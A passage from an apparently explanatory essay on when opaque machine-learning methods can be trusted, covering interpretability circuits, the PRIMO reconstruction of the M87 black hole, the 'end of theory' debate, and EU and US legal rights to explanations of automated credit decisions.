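Oh and Jin say their argument also covers the circuits of mechanistic interpretability, and this seems right. When researchers switch off a neuron to test a circuit, they experiment on the network, not on borrowers. Sun and Toneva designed some networks that check a list of numbers by sorting it and others that check it by counting. We could not learn from a complete account of one of these circuits which method a person uses to check the same list.

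But a circuit can suggest a better hypothesis than a feature attribution can. A high attribution score for a recent move gives the economist reason only to look at people who move. If a circuit shows that the network combines "moved recently" with "new employer", she can check whether people get into trouble when they change jobs and homes at once.

Neuroscience is a partial exception, because there the parts of the network can represent parts of the phenomenon. Buijsman and Durán describe a proposal that the brain forms concepts such as "chair" much as image classifiers do, by simplifying what it sees in successive steps. If so, a circuit in the classifier suggests a hypothesis about the brain that neuroscientists can test. The match is far from complete, since changing a few pixels can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, a mistake people don't make. Such errors can show that the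 two systems work differently, but agreement on the same pictures would not prove that they work alike.

### A sharper picture of a black hole

In 2017, the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, observed the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) use the telescope's work to ask when astronomers can trust opaque methods.

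Each pair of telescopes measures how strongly one pattern of stripes is present in the image, and the further apart the telescopes are, the finer the stripes. With telescopes at only five locations, most of the patterns were missing and very different pictures fitted the data, so software had to fill the gaps using assumptions. The first image, published in 2019, came from several methods that assumed only general properties, such as smoothness. These methods could have produced many other shapes, but their results agreed on a ring with a dark centre. Estimates of the ring's diameter ranged from 39 to 45 microarcseconds, roughly the size an orange on the Moon would appear from Earth.

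Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues reanalysed the same data with machine learning in *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (2023). They used over 30,000 simulated images of hot gas around black holes to extract basic patterns that can be added together to make such images. They then searched for mixtures of 20 of these patterns that fitted the telescopes' measurements.

This method, PRIMO, fills the gaps using patterns that usually occur together in the simulations. Suppose one fine pattern of stripes was always half as strong as a coarse one in the simulations. If the telescopes measured 10 for the coarse stripes and could not measure the fine ones, PRIMO would fill in 5. That is a good inference if the real black hole resembles the simulated ones.

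The new ring was 41.5 ± 0.6 microarcseconds in diameter, which agreed with the earlier estimates. But it was much thinner, with a width of about 23% of its diameter. Earlier methods had only put an upper limit of about 50% on that figure.

Astronomers already knew about the ring, and they can estimate its size without machine learning. For a very thin ring, the signal first drops to a minimum when the telescopes are a certain distance apart. If *b* is that distance in billions of wavelengths, then

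diameter ≈ 42 × (3.75 / *b*) microarcseconds

The minimum was at about 3.75 billion wavelengths, or some 4,900 kilometres, which gives a diameter of 42 microarcseconds. The ring's width was a new result. It matters because the edge of the black hole's shadow lies somewhere within the ring, so a thinner ring leaves less doubt about the size of the shadow and therefore the black hole's mass. Machine learning supplied a measurement here, but nearly all of the understanding came from existing physics, because astronomers know where the edge lies from simulations and the theory of gravity, not from PRIMO.

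PRIMO is not a neural network, and Doboszewski and Elder do not consider its method especially opaque. They worry more about the simulations. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, astronomers compared simulations with eleven observations, and none matched them all. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. The simulations may lack some physics, or one of the observations may be wrong, and nobody can tell which explanation is right. A method trained on these simulations could reproduce their faults. The simulations of M87 are less worrying because a clear group of them fits the observations.

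In *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022), PRIMO recovered the main features of a simulated black hole with a spin absent from the training images. The test image came from the same kind of simulation as the training images, so the test could not reveal a mistake in the physics they share. A version trained on random blobs also recovered images of black holes, though it needed more patterns. That result is better evidence that the main features come from the data.

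Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque method if its training data are varied, its users track possible biases, and they have tested it where other methods already give good results. Beyond that range, its results should agree with those of independent methods. The finest details in PRIMO's image are too small for the telescopes to resolve, so nobody can check them this way. PRIMO is also not fully independent of the first image, because its simulations used a black hole mass derived partly from that image. Doboszewski and Elder therefore do not consider conclusions from these details reliable. Medeiros and colleagues published a blurred version of PRIMO's image alongside the sharp one, and warned that the data do not require a faint extension at the bottom of the ring, although simulations often show one.

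In one example from cosmology, researchers trained a network on simulated universes until it could use a single galaxy to estimate how much matter its universe contained, to within about 10%. It failed on galaxies from a different family of simulations. The network had evidently learned something about the first family, but nobody knows what.

### Can data replace theory?

Many people once expected data to make theory unnecessary. *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) argued that with enough data, scientists could stop looking for models and let algorithms find the patterns. "Correlation is enough," wrote Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired*. He pointed out that Google ranked web pages by the links to them, without knowing why one page was better than another. He also cited the biologist Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA from the ocean and discovered thousands of species, but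 knew almost nothing about them beyond their DNA.

Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?*, a reply from the same month, explains what is wrong with this. More data can rule out chance, but chance is not the main reason correlation differs from causation. In 100 records, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation stronger than 0.2 about one time in twenty, and in a million records that threshold falls to 0.002. But the asthmatics with pneumonia would look just as safe in ten million records as in ten thousand, because the doctors' extra care would affect the outcomes in both sets.

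*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises another objection, a mathematical one from the philosopher Mel Andrews. It rests on the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which prove that no method of learning from examples works best for every problem. In the lender example, four rules fitted the files equally well, one for each possible way of treating the two missing kinds of applicant. If each rule is equally likely to be correct, every learning method will be right about those two kinds half of the time on average. To do better, a method has to favour some rules over others, and the data cannot justify that preference.

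Anderson's own examples rely on theory. Google ranked pages on the assumption that people tend to link to pages they find useful. Venter could count an unfamiliar sequence as a new species only because biologists knew how DNA differs between species.

People also make theoretical choices when they prepare data for a network. Deep Patient's developers left out HIV because it depends so much on behaviour. The developers of the network that predicted sexual orientation used only two labels, which they treated as fixed, and trained it only on pictures of white Americans who had stated their orientation on a dating site. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that finds asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble telescope. It learned from 1,488 trails that 11,482 volunteers had identified, so its training data depended on their idea of what a trail looks like.

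Explaining the network afterwards still involves theory. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers bring their own ideas to every stage, from choosing a problem to interpreting what they find. For example, a researcher who labels a neuron "moved recently" is applying one of these ideas.

Still, Anderson was partly right. *Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024) objects that calling everything theory-laden says little, and that the theory people need to build a model differs from the theory they need to use it. The developers of the melanoma network needed correct diagnoses for their pictures, but they did not need to know how the cancer changes the skin. Machine learning can often predict well without a theory of the mechanism, but people still have to decide what to measure and what to predict. Even the lender has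 to decide whether a borrower who pays everything back a year late counts as having repaid, and its network will learn to predict repayment by that definition.

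## What does the law require to be explained?

To object to being refused a loan, Dana needs some information from the lender, but she doesn't need to understand why people repay loans. The lender may owe her the reasons for her own refusal, an explanation of how its system works, or both. What it owes her depends on where she lives and, in the European Union, on how courts interpret a few lines of data protection law.

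### Two kinds of explanation

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes explanations of *system functionality* from explanations of *specific decisions*. An explanation of functionality covers a system's general logic, purpose and expected consequences. For example, a credit-scoring company might describe the types of data it considers and how a low score affects interest rates. An explanation of a specific decision gives the reasons for one person's result, such as how much each fact about her counted.

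Before a decision, a company can normally explain only the system's functionality, because there is no decision yet to explain. Afterwards, it can explain both the functionality and the decision. Wachter and colleagues allow one exception, for a simple model that the company has fully disclosed. For example, anyone who has Rule A could tell Dana why the lender will refuse her before she applies.

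An explanation of functionality can contain much less than a global explanation. A lender that tells applicants it considers income, debt and credit history has described its general logic in this sense, but that description fits Rule A, Rule B and 216 other rules equally well.

### What the GDPR provides

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

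Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to tell people about automated decision-making when collecting their data, or soon after getting it from someone else. The notice must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request, before or after a decision.

None of these articles mentions an explanation of the decision reached. Only recital 71 in the preamble does, and courts can use a recital to interpret a rule but not as a rule itself. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR gives people only a "right to be informed" about a system's functionality. They pointed out that the European Parliament's draft put a right to explanation in the binding text and that negotiators moved it to the preamble. They also argued that Article 15 repeats the wording used for notices that companies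 send before any decision, so it probably means the same thing. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that although no provision is called a right to explanation, the right is real because Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to meaningful information.

### A ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

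An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the second court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said it should disclose the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores that the same rule produced over the surrounding year.

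The Court of Justice set a different standard. CK can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because people cannot readily understand them. Complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. The judges based the standard on the purpose of the information, which is to let people use their right to contest a decision. They called this a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result, which goes beyond the limited right Wachter and colleagues had found.

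The company's remark about equal weighting shows why vague statements fail as well. Suppose the lender refuses Dana and tells her only that its three criteria count equally. If this means that the decision depends only on how many she meets, eight possible rules are consistent with her refusal, including one that refuses everybody.

The standard resembles epistemic transparency because it depends on what the recipient can grasp, but the explanation must also be faithful to the procedure "actually applied". An explanation can be both short and faithful only if the procedure has a short description. The lender could meet the standard for the long tree with one sentence about odd numbers. For a network with no such summary, a short explanation would have to leave out most of the procedure.

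As one way to do this, the judges said that a national court in a case like CK's could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* because explaining a system's internal workings faces legal and technical barriers. How much of the general rule these explanations reveal depends on how many the company gives. If the lender tells Dana that low debt would have been enough, 64 of the 256 possible rules still fit. If it adds that a long credit history would also have been enough, 32 fit. If it gave her the result for every combination of answers, she would know the whole rule. Nobody could read such a list for a real application form, so national courts will have to decide how much variation an explanation must cover.

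Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must show the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access when it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Although the formula would be useless to CK, an official may still see it and be able to check whether the short explanation she receives is true.

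### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has stricter rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Anyone who puts such a system on the market must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and show it to the authorities on request. Under Annex IV, the documentation must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, where the training data came from, and how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. The system must also keep logs automatically and come with instructions that help users interpret its output.

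Most of this concerns the learning procedure and the model's reliability. The developer of the lender's network could supply all of it without knowing how the network combines facts about an applicant. So "general logic" must mean something weaker here than the logic a person understands when a system is transparent to her, since requiring the stronger kind would exclude every opaque model from high-risk uses, which the Act does not do.

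Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a decision affecting her based on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that the right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply, or cases where other EU law already provides it.

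Because of this last exception, AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect beside the GDPR. It should matter most when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer reads the network's score, studies Dana's payslips and refuses her, the decision may not be solely automated, so the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 would still entitle Dana to know what part the score played. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR therefore covers some decisions that a person formally signs. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC insists that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

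### Which rules apply in December 2026?

The EU postponed part of the AI Act in July 2026, so many guides to the Act are out of date. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, general date | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
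| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the standards only in October 2026. The documentation duties for credit scoring are therefore not yet in force.

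It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian government guide, gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. The amendment did not change that general date, and the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. On paper, the right already exists, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027.

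Another amended provision makes the right even harder to use at present. For high-risk systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, the Act will apply to the companies involved only if they later change the design significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A lender's current system falls under this provision. Dana could argue that Annex III has listed credit scoring since 2024 and that Article 86 refers to that list, but she would be safer relying on the GDPR.

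### The American rule

United States law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so a notice could just read "length of residence".

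The commentary accepts two ways of finding the main reasons for a decision made with a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons for the same decision.

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
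|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| Debt | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Credit history | 12 | 15 | 18 |

She loses most on income (10 points) when compared with all applicants, but most on debt (10 points) and least on income (3 points) when compared with those who just passed. Both answers are correct because each depends on the comparison group, just as Amir's SHAP scores depended on the baseline. The American rule gives her something to act on quickly and without a lawsuit, but no right to learn the scoring system's general logic.

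### Contesting a decision

The argument for explaining single decisions is that people cannot object to reasons they don't know. How much Dana needs to know depends on her objection. If the lender has recorded her debt wrongly, she only needs to see her data, and Article 15 entitles her to a copy. If she thinks it unreasonable to refuse people just for having high debt and a short history, she needs to know that this is why the lender refused her. If she suspects that the lender treats people from her neighbourhood worse, an explanation of her own refusal cannot show whether she is right.

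Several researchers doubt that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for an opaque model after the fact, are enough for this purpose. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that the company and the person contesting its decision have opposing interests. The company chooses the method and its settings, different choices give different explanations, and nobody can show that any one of them is the true explanation. A lender, for example, can therefore pick the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

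This objection is strongest for feature attributions. A counterfactual leaves the lender less freedom, because an authority can check it by running the model on the changed data. But the lender can still choose among true counterfactuals. It could tell Dana that a longer credit history would have been enough, which she can't change this year, without mentioning that lower debt would also have been enough. If the record of her debt is wrong, she may never find out that it mattered.

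Even a complete and honest explanation may not give Dana what she needs. *Beyond Explainability* (Henin and Le Métayer, 2021) distinguishes explaining a decision (describing how it came about) from justifying it (showing that it meets some standard, such as a law). "Your debt was too high" explains Dana's refusal but doesn't show that the lender set a reasonable limit. *Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante et al., 2024) argues that a contestable system must also be able to assess people's objections and revise its decisions. One explanation in a letter does neither, though it can help Dana see where to start.

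### Knowing the rules in advance

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for a broader right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases it on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. People need to know the rules to plan ahead and to hold an institution to account when it goes wrong. She concludes that they have a right to an explanation of the rules and what justifies them, as well as how the rules led to a decision.

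Dana's refusal letter comes too late for the first purpose. If she had known Rule A a year earlier, she could have paid off her debt before applying. For the second purpose, she and other applicants need to compare how the rule treats different people, which they can't do from their separate letters.

Vredenburgh's argument applies most clearly to institutions that people cannot avoid, such as a benefits office. Someone refused by one bank can try another, but this helps little if every bank buys its scores from the same agency. A common objection is that people who know the rules will game them, for example by asking for a higher credit limit to improve their debt ratio. That is a good reason to keep some details secret or to stop using facts that are so easy to manipulate, but a weaker reason to hide a rule about debts that people must actually repay.

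Planning also requires the rule to last. If the lender retrains its network every month, even a perfect explanation of today's network may mislead someone who plans to apply next year. A promise about all the lender's future models would help her more. For instance, the lender could promise that paying off debt will never turn an approval into a refusal. It can keep that promise by using only monotone rules, and Dana can rely on it without knowing any of the rules in full.

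### From one decision to a family

| Duty | Who receives the information | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | the refused applicant | one decision |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | everyone whose data the company processes this way | one system, in outline |
| GDPR, Article 15, after C-203/22 | a person who asks | one decision and the procedure behind it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | an affected person who asks | one decision and the system's part in it |
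| AI Act, technical documentation | the authorities | one system and how its developer trained it |
| AI Act, planned changes | the authorities | future versions of the system |

The last duty comes closest to requiring knowledge of a family of systems. A high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification needs a new assessment. If the system continues to learn in use, its developer can avoid the new assessment by describing in advance the changes and the measures that will keep the system within the law. To describe them honestly, the developer has to know something about models that do not exist yet.

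A developer could give such a description for a class of monotone functions. For an ordinary neural network, the developer could instead promise to test each new version and withdraw any whose accuracy for a stated group falls below a stated level. The developer can do this without understanding how the versions produce their decisions, but it protects only the groups named in the promise.
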